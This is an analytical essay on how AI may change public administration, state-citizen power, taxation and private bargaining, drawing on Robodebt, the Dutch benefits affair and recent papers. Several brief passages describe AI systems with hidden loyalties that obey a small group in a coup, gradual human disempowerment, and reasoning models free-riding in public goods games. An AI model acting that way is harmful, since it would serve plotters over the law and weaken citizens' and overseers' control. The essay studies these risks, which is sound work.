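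When AI increases an office's output faster than its capacity to check decisions, more errors can go uncorrected. For example, an office might make 10,000 decisions a year and get 2 percent of them wrong. If its reviewers catch half of the 200 errors, 100 wrong decisions remain. If AI then raises output to 100,000 decisions with the same error rate, the reviewers have much less time for each file. If they catch only a fifth of the 2,000 errors, 1,600 wrong decisions remain.

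The true share of wrong decisions has risen from 1 percent to 1.6 percent, and 16 times as many people have received a wrong decision. The office's own records would make this look like an improvement, because reviewers used to catch errors in 1 percent of all decisions and now catch them in 0.4 percent.

AI can also improve the office's work. If it reduced the original error rate from 2 percent to below 1.25 percent, a smaller share of final decisions would be wrong than before, even with the weaker checks. Claimants might also get their answers sooner. But to know whether AI has made its final decisions more or less accurate, the office has to measure the errors its reviewers miss.

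### Niu's test of the theory

Niu expects highly digital administrations to absorb failures internally, so that the public hears of fewer of them. Niu tested this with data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study compared each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, listed any incident for that country the following year. A score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about a 10 percentage point lower chance of a recorded incident.

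This is weak evidence. The main estimate rests on 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. A second model meets the 5 percent threshold, but it uses just six countries, too few for reliable margins of error. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the annual data contain fewer independent measurements than they appear to.

The outcome measured is also far from what the theory describes. The database covers AI failures of all kinds, including private companies' failures, and a good online tax service has little effect on whether a newspaper reports a self-driving car accident. Niu also found that the index did not predict the rate of incidents, and treats this as a sign that digital administration hides failures without making them less frequent. But that analysis includes all 80 observations, some from years with no recorded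 incident, so it does not isolate what happens once failures become visible.

Niu describes the exercise as a plausibility probe and concedes that it can't distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that conceals them, because neither would have failures on record. That concession is more useful than the regression, since it means that a fall in complaints doesn't prove to a minister that a new system works.

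### How officials lose skill

A verification gap can also grow because officials forget how to do the work, or never learn. This danger is central to Hartzog and Silbey's argument that AI destroys institutions. In a 2026 review of their article for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz explains that they see expertise as something people pass on slowly through structured work together. New caseworkers learn by drafting decisions and having a senior colleague correct them. If AI writes nine out of ten drafts, a trainee needs ten years to get the drafting practice that used to take one.

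The damage might take years to appear. Most of the people checking AI drafts today learned the job without AI. As they retire, the share of errors caught could fall, even if the software never changes. An office that measured accuracy only in the first year would miss this decline.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI short-circuits decision-making by removing points of reflection and conflict, such as a meeting where someone objects to a draft. They say AI also isolates people, because someone who can ask a machine has less reason to ask a colleague. People who rarely deal with others, they argue, become less willing to accept shared rules. A benefits caseworker who asks a colleague about an odd case may learn that three others have seen the same problem. If they each asked a chatbot instead, no one would see the pattern unless someone collected and studied the conversations.

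Some of their material documents current events. Horwitz notes that they discuss efforts to streamline the US government with AI, which they describe as crude and opaque, and the large volume of cheap or false AI text that news organisations now compete with. The larger claim, that AI will destroy the rule of law, universities and the press, is an inference. The American examples also mix the effects of AI with those of political decisions, since a government determined to cut staff and bypass procedure can do a lot of harm without AI.

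Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, when real ones have serious flaws. In his version of the benefits office, caseworkers have ten minutes per file and nobody is free to train them, so an AI summary might be the first careful reading a claim gets. Perlman favours weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each application separately. Horwitz, who is more sympathetic to the article, suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are in effect arguing for precaution, because they think the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. He adds that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were declining well before AI, which he sees as speeding up that decline.

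The damage is probably easier to reverse in some offices than in others. An agency that keeps experienced staff can withdraw a bad tool and go back to training people, but if it has dismissed them, it may have nobody left who can do the job or teach it.

There is little evidence on whether using AI improves or erodes officials' skills. In the Department for Business and Trade's interviews, a user with dyslexia said that Copilot had made them more confident at reporting, and a non-native English speaker said it helped them communicate more effectively. These benefits concern what people can do with the tool. An agency would have to test officials from time to time without it to find out whether they are losing skill.

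### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two governments delegated decisions to automated systems before language models were widely available, with disastrous results. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) tried to recover overpaid benefits by comparing people's reported fortnightly income with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year. A person who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and spent six months on benefits, would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

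The calculation was simple arithmetic and the error was easy to explain, but the scheme treated its results as correct and left people to prove them wrong. Niu argues that this made it practically impossible for many poor people to contest their debts, and that the automated system shielded the cabinet from the effects of its policy.

The history only partly supports Niu's account. The public could see the failure early on, but complaints and publicity did not force the government to stop. Complaints were in the news by early 2017, and Australia's ombudsman published a report on the scheme that April. The government continued the scheme for more than two years after that, until it conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on income averaging was unlawful. It then abandoned the method and repaid people, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

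In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-classification system to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. According to Niu, the system's risk indicators included dual nationality. Flagged parents faced rigid enforcement and debt collection, and some had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Caseworkers could still review individual files, but in practice they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt.

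Parents, a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament spent years bringing the affair to light. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found an unprecedented injustice that violated principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state set up a compensation scheme. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, examined the affair that year and emphasised rigid enforcement, weak procedural safeguards and the lack of effective remedies. The classification system helped determine which families came under suspicion. A fairer algorithm would have spread the suspicion differently, but the penalties would have been just as severe because they came from harsh rules.

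### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Requiring an official to approve each decision is a weak safeguard on its own. Dutch caseworkers could overrule the fraud classification, but this did not protect the parents. Niu also cites experimental research on automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's recommendation. Approval is a stronger safeguard when the official has the time, the skill and the original file needed to reach a different answer.

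Training for users has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had trained themselves for at least two hours were more satisfied with Copilot, but that does not show that they caught more of its mistakes.

Outside review has the strongest historical support. A court case ended Robodebt's method of calculating debts, and a parliamentary inquiry established what had happened to Dutch parents. Courts and inquiries can demand documents and require a government to answer, which a single claimant can't. But in both cases this took years, and by then the harm was widespread, so outside review works best as a last resort after faster checks.

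Good evidence also supports testing a tool on the actual task before adopting it, because the measured trials found differences that a survey of satisfied users would miss. An office that relied on the average time saving might use AI for both summaries and data analysis, although in the department's small test it helped with summaries and made data analysis worse.

Random audits are faster than courts and do not depend on anyone complaining. If a fault affects 1 percent of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected case. This argument for audits is mathematical, and the probability is about the same whether an office makes 10,000 decisions or 100,000. The auditors must work from the original records and be able to recognise the fault, so audits depend on keeping skilled staff.

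Niu proposes other safeguards that are promising but untested. A system could log each document it found but excluded, and why, so that auditors could see whether it regularly drops evidence that favours claimants. In high-stakes cases, officials would have to look at the sources or write down their reasons before approving a draft. Five extra minutes on each of 100,000 decisions would take only about 8,300 hours a year, the work of fewer than five officials. But officials under pressure might spend those minutes clicking through the extra screens instead of checking the case.

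## How AI could shift power between states and citizens

A court case in Australia and a parliamentary inquiry in the Netherlands eventually held those governments to account for their automated benefit systems. They could do so because both governments still had to obey judges and answer to parliaments. AI could shift power toward governments by making it cheaper to watch and punish people, or away from them by helping private groups escape their control. It could also make governments less dependent on the people they govern, and some researchers fear that this slower change could become permanent.

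### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out their theory of liberty in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) graphs the theory with the power of civil society on the horizontal axis, the power of the state on the vertical axis, and the corridor running diagonally between them. A country above the corridor has a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its people (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). A country below it has a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, which in the extreme case is an "absent Leviathan". Inside the corridor, the state has enough power to enforce the law, and society has enough to make the state obey the law too.

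The corridor is narrowest where the state and society are both weak, and it widens as both grow stronger. A country can leave it and come back. In Songhori's reconstruction, Chile left with the 1973 coup, when the state's power jumped and society's collapsed, and moved back towards the corridor after democracy returned in 1990.

New technology can shift the balance of power even if nobody intends it to. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that factory employment made mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power against ruling elites. Democracies adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining. If this is right, a technology that replaces large workforces could weaken society relative to the state without giving the state any new powers.

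### Two ways out of the corridor

Governments can regulate only what they can observe. Birth registers, company accounts and similar records give them a view of society, which the political scientist James C. Scott called "legibility". AI could analyse camera footage continuously, whereas police now usually look at it after someone reports a crime. Bullock and colleagues expect that as monitoring gets cheaper, governments will enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor activities that nobody used to watch.

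Bullock and colleagues illustrate the problem with Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police rarely enforce the rule. In 2022 the US road safety regulator ended the practice through a recall, holding the cars to a standard that Bullock and colleagues think people would find draconian if it applied to them.

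Suppose police fine drivers $100 for one rolling stop in 50, so each one costs a driver $2 on average. If cameras catch every rolling stop, each costs $100. The average penalty is then 50 times as high, although no legislature voted to raise it. Lawmakers could cut the fine to $2, which would keep the average penalty the same and treat all drivers alike. Perfect enforcement is much more dangerous when the law is oppressive. If police can only occasionally enforce a ban on criticising the government, an opposition can survive, but it may not survive if they can catch everyone who breaks the ban.

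AI could also leave the state too weak relative to society. It could help people create false identities or financial structures too complex for investigators to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any office can track. If private groups adopt AI faster than the government does, the government may lose the ability to enforce its rules, and people may then stop believing it has the right to make them.

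Both could happen in the same country. An employee whose wages are automatically reported to the tax office would become even more visible to the state, while a rich investor could pay for AI that makes his money harder to trace by spreading it across companies in several countries. The state would be overbearing towards the employee and almost absent for the investor. The corridor graph can't show this difference because it gives each country a single position.

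### Decisions, agencies and elections

The effects Bullock and colleagues describe at the levels of decisions, agencies and democratic feedback are mostly predictions, because their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

AI could make individual government decisions fairer. The US tax authority uses simple software to open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, because fixed rules are enough to check their returns. It therefore audits claimants at a high rate, especially Black single mothers. A more capable system could ignore their trivial discrepancies and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But the threat of dismissal or prosecution can't restrain an AI system as it does an official. If many agencies use the same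 underlying model, one fault could also affect all of them at once.

Within an agency, AI could carry out a legislature's instructions more faithfully than staff with their own aims. This helps if the staff are corrupt or prejudiced, but does harm if the instructions are unlawful. A minister who wants to deny benefits to a region that votes for the opposition now needs hundreds of caseworkers to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If one system decides every claim, the minister needs only the few people who can change its instructions. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this centralised control may be the most important danger within agencies. The verification gap increases the danger, because officials who approve decisions they cannot check may not notice that the instructions have changed.

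The third level includes elections and public participation. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict a person's policy preferences. This work could lead to a "digital twin" that votes on that person's behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that was right 99 percent of the time would be a reasonable proxy for someone without the time or knowledge to take part.

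Even that level of accuracy might not be enough. Suppose 10 million people vote on a proposal, and 5.04 million of them support it. If 1 percent of twins on each side vote wrongly, the proposal still passes with about 5.039 million votes. But if the twins all run on a model with a slight bias, and all 100,000 errors turn yes votes into no votes, the proposal gets only 4.94 million votes and fails. Whoever trains the model could therefore decide a close vote while almost every citizen finds that their own twin works well. Bullock and colleagues also worry about dignity, since people who hand over their vote may lose the chance to take a meaningful part in governing themselves.

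### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the state without a coup or any AI system turning against them. It says that states serve their people partly because of elections, but also because states need the taxes, labour and military service that people supply and can withhold. Even dictators depend on people, for example to staff the police.

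AI could weaken each kind of dependence, as the table shows.

| What the state needs | How this gives people influence | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments have to keep people productive and willing to pay | Profits from AI replace wages as the main source of revenue |
| Labour in government | Officials can question, delay or refuse instructions | AI systems do the work |
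| Soldiers and police | They can disobey, or refuse to defend the government | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance need fewer people |
| Public order | Leaders fear mass protest | Surveillance detects protests before they grow |

Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace staff with AI. It may be cheaper, and a country that refuses to use it could fall behind its rivals. Leaders may also like a workforce that takes no bribes and never forms a power base of its own.

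Once a government depends less on its people, it loses less by ignoring them. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The laws might become so complex that people couldn't understand them without AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people might enjoy less crime, better services and growing wealth but have little say in how the country is run. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to keep basic freedoms or even meet their basic needs.

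Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and sharing out the money, would shift the problem to the state. People who once supported the government with their taxes would rely on it for their income, which would give it economic power over them.

The argument that people would lose influence is persuasive, since a threat to strike has little effect when a machine can do the job. It is less clear that this influence is the main reason governments treat people well. Many democracies spend heavily on people with severe disabilities who will never pay much tax or serve in the army. Voting, moral beliefs and family ties also shape what governments do, and Kulveit and colleagues have to show that these would weaken too. They argue that AI could also come to dominate culture, which would affect what people believe and demand, but their conclusion then depends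 on another large prediction.

### Taxes, wars and oil

Kulveit and colleagues base part of their argument on *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), by the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with the people who could supply money and soldiers for war, and that subjects gained rights, services and representation in return.

A state that depends on its people may try to control them instead of bargaining with them or serving them. In Tilly's history, rulers in commercial regions had to negotiate with merchants, whose wealth was hard to seize, but rulers in Russia got much of what they needed by force. Mass schooling is a similar case. Agustina Paglayan argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that governments expanded schooling after violent internal conflicts to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite her paper, but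 they present mass schooling as a response to the state's need for its citizens.

States that live on oil revenue are the closest modern comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes from resource rents instead of taxes. A government with enough oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their money. It can also buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

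Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross compared many countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and did not find that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised foreign oil companies and began to keep much more of the money.

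If Andersen and Ross are right, profits from AI would change a country's politics only once its government captured a large share of them. There is also better evidence that oil helps existing dictators stay in power than that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison with oil may therefore be a more useful warning for authoritarian countries than for established democracies.

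### A state that is no poorer but needs workers less

Most rich countries tax income from work significantly more heavily than income from capital, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If the government takes 30 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income, it collects 18 from labour and 8 from capital, so 69 percent of its 26 in revenue comes from labour.

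Now suppose AI raises output to 120 while labour's share falls to 30 percent. Workers earn 36 and owners earn 84. At the same tax rates, the government collects 10.8 from workers and 16.8 from owners, for a total of 27.6, of which only 39 percent comes from labour. The government is no poorer, but it depends less on workers for revenue. A strike that cut labour income by a tenth would now cost it 3.9 percent of its revenue in lost taxes on wages, compared with 6.9 percent before.

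Workers' income after tax has fallen from 42 to 25.2. Without raising taxes, the government could make up the difference of 16.8 only by giving workers everything it collects from capital, which would leave 10.8 for public services instead of 26. Alternatively, it could raise the tax on capital income to about 38 percent. If the higher tax did not reduce investment, it would pay for the old level of services, restore workers' income to 42 and still leave the owners with 52, compared with 32 before. The economy in this example can afford to protect workers, but workers have less influence to demand that protection.

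### Proposals for taxation under AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments should raise money if machines can do virtually all valuable work. According to the editor's note, Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, and the company had no input into the analysis.

In the first stage Korinek and Lockwood describe, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. They favour taxing consumption at this stage, because the tax applies whether the money spent came from wages or wealth, and a constant rate does not discourage saving. They would also tax rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. Unlike a tax on ordinary returns on capital, a tax on rents does not discourage investment, because the investment would still be worthwhile.

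In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more computing capacity. A tax on what people buy would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing resource, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent. For example, if AI capital of 1,000 grew by 10 percent in a year, the government would collect 40 in tax and leave 1,060 to keep growing.

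*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) puts more emphasis on who owns the computers and robots that run AI. Companies can copy AI software quickly and cheaply, but this hardware takes longer to build, so Growiec and colleagues expect most income eventually to go to the hardware's owners. The researchers favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself, or a universal basic income that grows with capital income and is funded by taxing capital.

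The two proposals differ partly because Korinek and Lockwood look for ways to raise and redistribute money without slowing growth, while Growiec and colleagues look for lasting reductions in inequality. The proposals also overlap, since Korinek and Lockwood list universal basic capital among the measures governments could take to prepare.

Other proposals would tax the use of AI directly. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should prioritize taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to final consumers in the first stage, like a sales tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead considers taxing companies' use of AI, because that use displaces workers. It notes that AI has no wage to tax, and that a general profits tax would also apply to profits unrelated to AI.

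Tokens are also hard to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports the writer Dave Friedman's objection that AI companies define their own tokens and could reduce the number without changing what their systems do. He also argues that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a $1 tax on a million tokens priced at $10 would go from 10 percent of the price to 20 times the price in a year.

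*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, opposes any tax on AI use because such a tax would discourage firms from adopting productive technology. It accepts that governments may need to rethink taxes on profits, capital gains and consumption, but a separate ITIF article (2026) warns that moving taxation from labour to capital could slow research and investment.

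These debates are mostly about revenue, growth and inequality. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues implies that the proposals also differ in how much influence they leave citizens with.

| Source of money | Whom the government would depend on |
|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Shoppers, but only if they have income that does not come from the government |
| Tax on capital income | The owners of capital |
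| Token tax | AI companies and their customers |
| State-owned investment fund | The companies it invests in, with little need for taxpayers |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, if the government taxes their shares and can't easily take them away |

The form of support affects people's bargaining power with the government. If the government gives someone $120 and charges a 20 percent consumption tax on everything they buy, it gets $20 back when they spend the money. The government would save money by ending the payments, so this person can't pressure it by withholding the tax. Someone who owns shares in AI companies has an independent income and something to bargain with.

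### Seizing power with AI

Coups usually need many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8 percent. If AI does most of their work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real conspirators choose their accomplices carefully and influence one another, but replacing people with AI still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

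In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They worry about AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law, and about hidden loyalties that someone might build into a system before the government adopts it. They also warn that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems. The plotters could be heads of government, military officers or executives of an AI company.

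To address these concerns, governments can require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, let independent experts search AI systems for hidden loyalties, and prevent any single office or company from controlling the most capable systems. These measures would also help against the gradual loss of influence, because they preserve people's ability to say no. But a government could follow all of them and still come to depend less on its citizens' taxes.

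### Dependence on a few AI companies

If a government needs fewer workers because of AI, it may depend more on the companies that supply the AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but extreme scenario in which a few companies control much of the world's cognitive labour. They could pressure a country by denying it access to essential systems, much as workers pressure a government with a national strike. Carvalho also expects governments to draw these companies into their security services, which would concentrate power further.

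A supplier has more power when it is harder to replace. Suppose a tax department pays $10 million a year for an AI system, and moving to an equivalent one would cost $25 million. Over a five-year contract, the supplier could raise its price by almost $5 million a year before leaving became cheaper. If moving cost only $5 million, the supplier could raise its price by less than $1 million a year. Governments can reduce their dependence by keeping their records in formats that other systems can read, and by retaining staff who could do the work if a system became unavailable. Carvalho notes that AI companies' power also depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models.

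Governments may also be reluctant to police companies they rely on. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that many of the large technology companies that governments oversee also supply them with security and surveillance systems. Trade-secret laws and the confidentiality of investigations can keep the public from learning how these systems work. The paper also cites the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, who said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become the US government's central operating system.

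Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape the law altogether, because a system that is not a legal person can't break a law or respond to a sanction. This is the weakest part of the argument, since courts can hold a car's driver or manufacturer liable even though the car isn't a legal person. The Australian government could not escape responsibility for Robodebt by blaming a computer. Proving who is at fault may well become harder as systems become more autonomous, but legislators can respond to this problem of evidence and enforcement, for instance by making whoever uses a system liable for the harm it does.

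AI companies also depend on governments. They need electricity, building permits and courts that enforce their contracts, and governments can tax, regulate or take over a company on their territory. Carvalho recalls that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. A small country that buys its AI from abroad has none of these powers over its supplier. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI, because the population receives none of them in either case.

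### Objections to the argument

People do not lose the right to vote when they stop paying income tax. Constitutions are hard to change, and retired people have a lot of political influence in many democracies, though most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections can continue while mattering less. That can happen, but a change in the tax base is not enough to cause it, because politicians who fear losing office still have a reason to serve voters, whoever funds the government. Voting protects people as long as it can remove a government and officials carry out the new government's decisions.

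Owners of capital also need the rule of law, because a government that can seize anyone's property can seize theirs. Bullock and colleagues note that merchants' demands for secure property and enforceable contracts helped lay the foundations of more centralised government in Europe. But those governments protected property long before most people could vote, so the law can serve owners without serving everyone. The objection would be stronger if ownership were more widely spread. Growiec and colleagues cite a measure of inequality that is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares in the United States, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything.

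AI may also strengthen citizens. It already helps people write appeals and bring lawsuits they would once have given up on, and it could help journalists search government records. But these gains depend on institutions that have to respond. A well-written appeal is of little use if the government can ignore the court, so the gains protect people best in countries already inside the corridor.

Finally, change may be slow. Growiec and colleagues write that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, and they attribute this to the time firms need to reorganise. Slow adoption would give governments time to spread ownership and strengthen oversight before workers lose much of their influence. But citizens could still lose power, because people may find it harder to organise against gradual change.

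### Which premises researchers can test now

Labour's share of income is the easiest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of US output for more than a century, a record that does not show the large fall they anticipate. Growiec and colleagues cite a study finding that AI development lowers labour's share across European regions, while ITIF denies that AI will reduce it. Tax records could also show whether governments are collecting less of their revenue from workers. Even a clear fall would support only the economic part of the argument, because governments might continue to serve people just as well.

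Researchers could test the political part by comparing governments whose sources of revenue change for reasons unrelated to their politics. For example, they could study whether towns that suddenly receive large tax payments from a new data centre become less responsive to residents than similar towns without one. If so, that would support the comparison with oil states. Researchers would learn little about repression from such a study, however, because town councils can't abolish elections or command an army.

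Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in courts and security forces, and the complexity of legislation. AI's role in security forces is the most relevant to people's ability to refuse orders, but governments have reason to keep it secret. Legislative complexity is easier to measure but less informative, because laws can become more complicated for many reasons unrelated to AI.

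A country's position in the corridor is also hard to measure. Songhori had four language models score twelve countries on the power of state and society, decade by decade, and most ended up roughly where Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would put them. But for most countries, changes in the state power scores were almost unrelated to changes in an expert rating of the state's control over its territory. That rating is narrower than state power and hardly moves in established states, so the mismatch doesn't prove the scores wrong. The models had also probably seen the expert ratings in training, which makes any agreement less convincing. Songhori's account of the Democratic Republic of the Congo also appears to contain an error, since it has state power peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu became president in 1965. Scores like these are too rough to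 show whether AI is moving a country out of the corridor.

A state that needs almost none of its people does not yet exist. Oil states come closest in how they raise money, but they still need human soldiers, police and officials.

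## How AI agents could change markets and private bargaining

People can also settle a conflict by making a deal, without an official deciding the outcome. Most disputes over smoke or noise are never settled this way, because arranging a deal would take more time and money than it is worth. Some economists and AI researchers think AI agents could remove this obstacle, which would leave less for the state to do.

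### Coase's argument in numbers

Suppose smoke from a workshop costs the laundry next door $8,000 a year, and a filter would cost the workshop $5,000 a year. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the workshop will fit the filter, because paying compensation would cost more. If the workshop has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can pay it $6,500 a year to fit the filter, which leaves each of them $1,500 better off. The law determines who pays, but the workshop fits the filter either way. If the filter cost $12,000 a year, the smoke would continue under either rule, which would cost the two businesses less in total. The businesses can reach these outcomes without a regulator knowing any of the figures.

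Now suppose the smoke harms 2,000 households by $4 a year each. The total harm is still $8,000, so the $5,000 filter is still worth fitting. But if reaching an agreement with each household costs $10, bargaining costs $20,000 and gains $3,000. If the workshop has the right to emit smoke, the smoke continues. As *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out, Coase acknowledged in 1960 that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

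### What AI agents might add

If an AI agent could represent each household for 10 cents, the bargaining would cost $200 and the deal would be worth making. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent names a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

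In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to make transactions much cheaper, but leave open whether people would be better off overall. Obadia (2026), in a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, claims AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. How far AI can cut them depends on each step of a deal.

An agent first has to learn what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easier with a house seller, who cares mostly about price and speed, than with a buyer, who cares about dozens of things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings after interviews of less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

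Agents can contact many possible partners at once, but they may still fail to trade. Imas and Krishnan, in an essay on whether AI agents will need money, gave each agent one good and made it want another. Barter worked in tiny groups, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 percent. A central planner helped slightly, and the agents never turned IOUs into money. When the researchers added an exchange with money, an institution the agents had not created themselves, the success rate rose to 100 percent.

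Agents have their clearest advantage in negotiation, because they do not get tired and can run many negotiations at once. Payment is also becoming easier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove their identity, but finds none for deciding who gets something when many agents want it.

To enforce agreements, Krier suggests automated escrow, in which software holds the money until it can confirm that both sides have kept their promises. This could work for the truck, since a sensor can record whether it entered the street. It would work less well for a dispute over whether a used bicycle was sold in good condition.

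### Rights, hold-outs and false prices

Bargaining can't begin until someone decides who has which right. Krier accepts that agents cannot settle whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise, and leaves that question to existing law and democratic politics. Who gets the right can affect the outcome as well as who pays, because people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

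When a deal needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for more. Suppose a developer would pay up to $200,000 to put up a building that ten homeowners dislike. Nine would accept $10,000 each and one would accept $30,000, so the harm to them totals $120,000, less than the building is worth to the developer. If the developer pays each owner the price they name, an owner who would accept $10,000 can ask for $50,000 and get it. But if three owners do this, the total rises to $240,000, which is more than the developer would pay, and the deal fails.

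Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately states a minimum and all receive the same price, so that exaggerating does not raise anyone's payment. But if nobody may receive less than their minimum, the price must be at least $30,000 each. The developer would then owe at least $300,000, and the deal would fail even if everyone were honest. The owner with the highest minimum would also still affect the price.

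Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through without an outside subsidy. This holds when each side's valuation is private and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. Faster negotiation does not change this, because people can tell their agents to misstate what a deal is worth to them.

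Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim. If the annual rate were 1 percent, an owner who blocked a building by valuing a house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage exaggeration, but it would also fall on people who honestly value their homes highly, and it requires a government that can collect it.

The effects of unequal wealth are harder to fix by improving the bargaining procedure. Suppose a detour costs a truck $3, residents of a rich street ask $5 to let it through, and residents of a poor street ask $1 because they need the money. The truck will take the poor street, even if children on both streets have equally severe asthma. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for poorer people and equal votes on some community decisions. The agents would help people negotiate, but would not reduce their need for money.

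### Free-riding when bargaining costs nothing

Suppose the 2,000 households have agents that negotiate for free, and the workshop has the right to emit smoke. The agents propose that each household pay $2.50 towards the $5,000 filter. Every household would gain $1.50. But, as in the contribution game, a household that refused would do even better if the rest paid, because it would save $2.50 and still breathe the clean air.

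The agents could write a contract that takes effect only if all 2,000 households sign. But if one refused, the other 1,999 could still buy the filter by each paying about a tenth of a cent more, so the threat to cancel is not credible. If they did insist on every signature, a single household that didn't mind the smoke could block the deal.

Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to demand payment from a polluting factory. This is easier than getting residents to pay for a public good, because the residents receive money and the coalition can limit payments to those who join. Agents cannot withhold a public good such as clean air from residents who refuse to pay for it.

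*The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. Even if the firms could negotiate for free, each would still gain by automating, no matter what the others did. Delegating the decision to AI may not help, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models built to reason became free-riders in public goods games. A government that instead taxes all 2,000 households has to estimate how much they value the clean air.

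### Experiments with agent marketplaces

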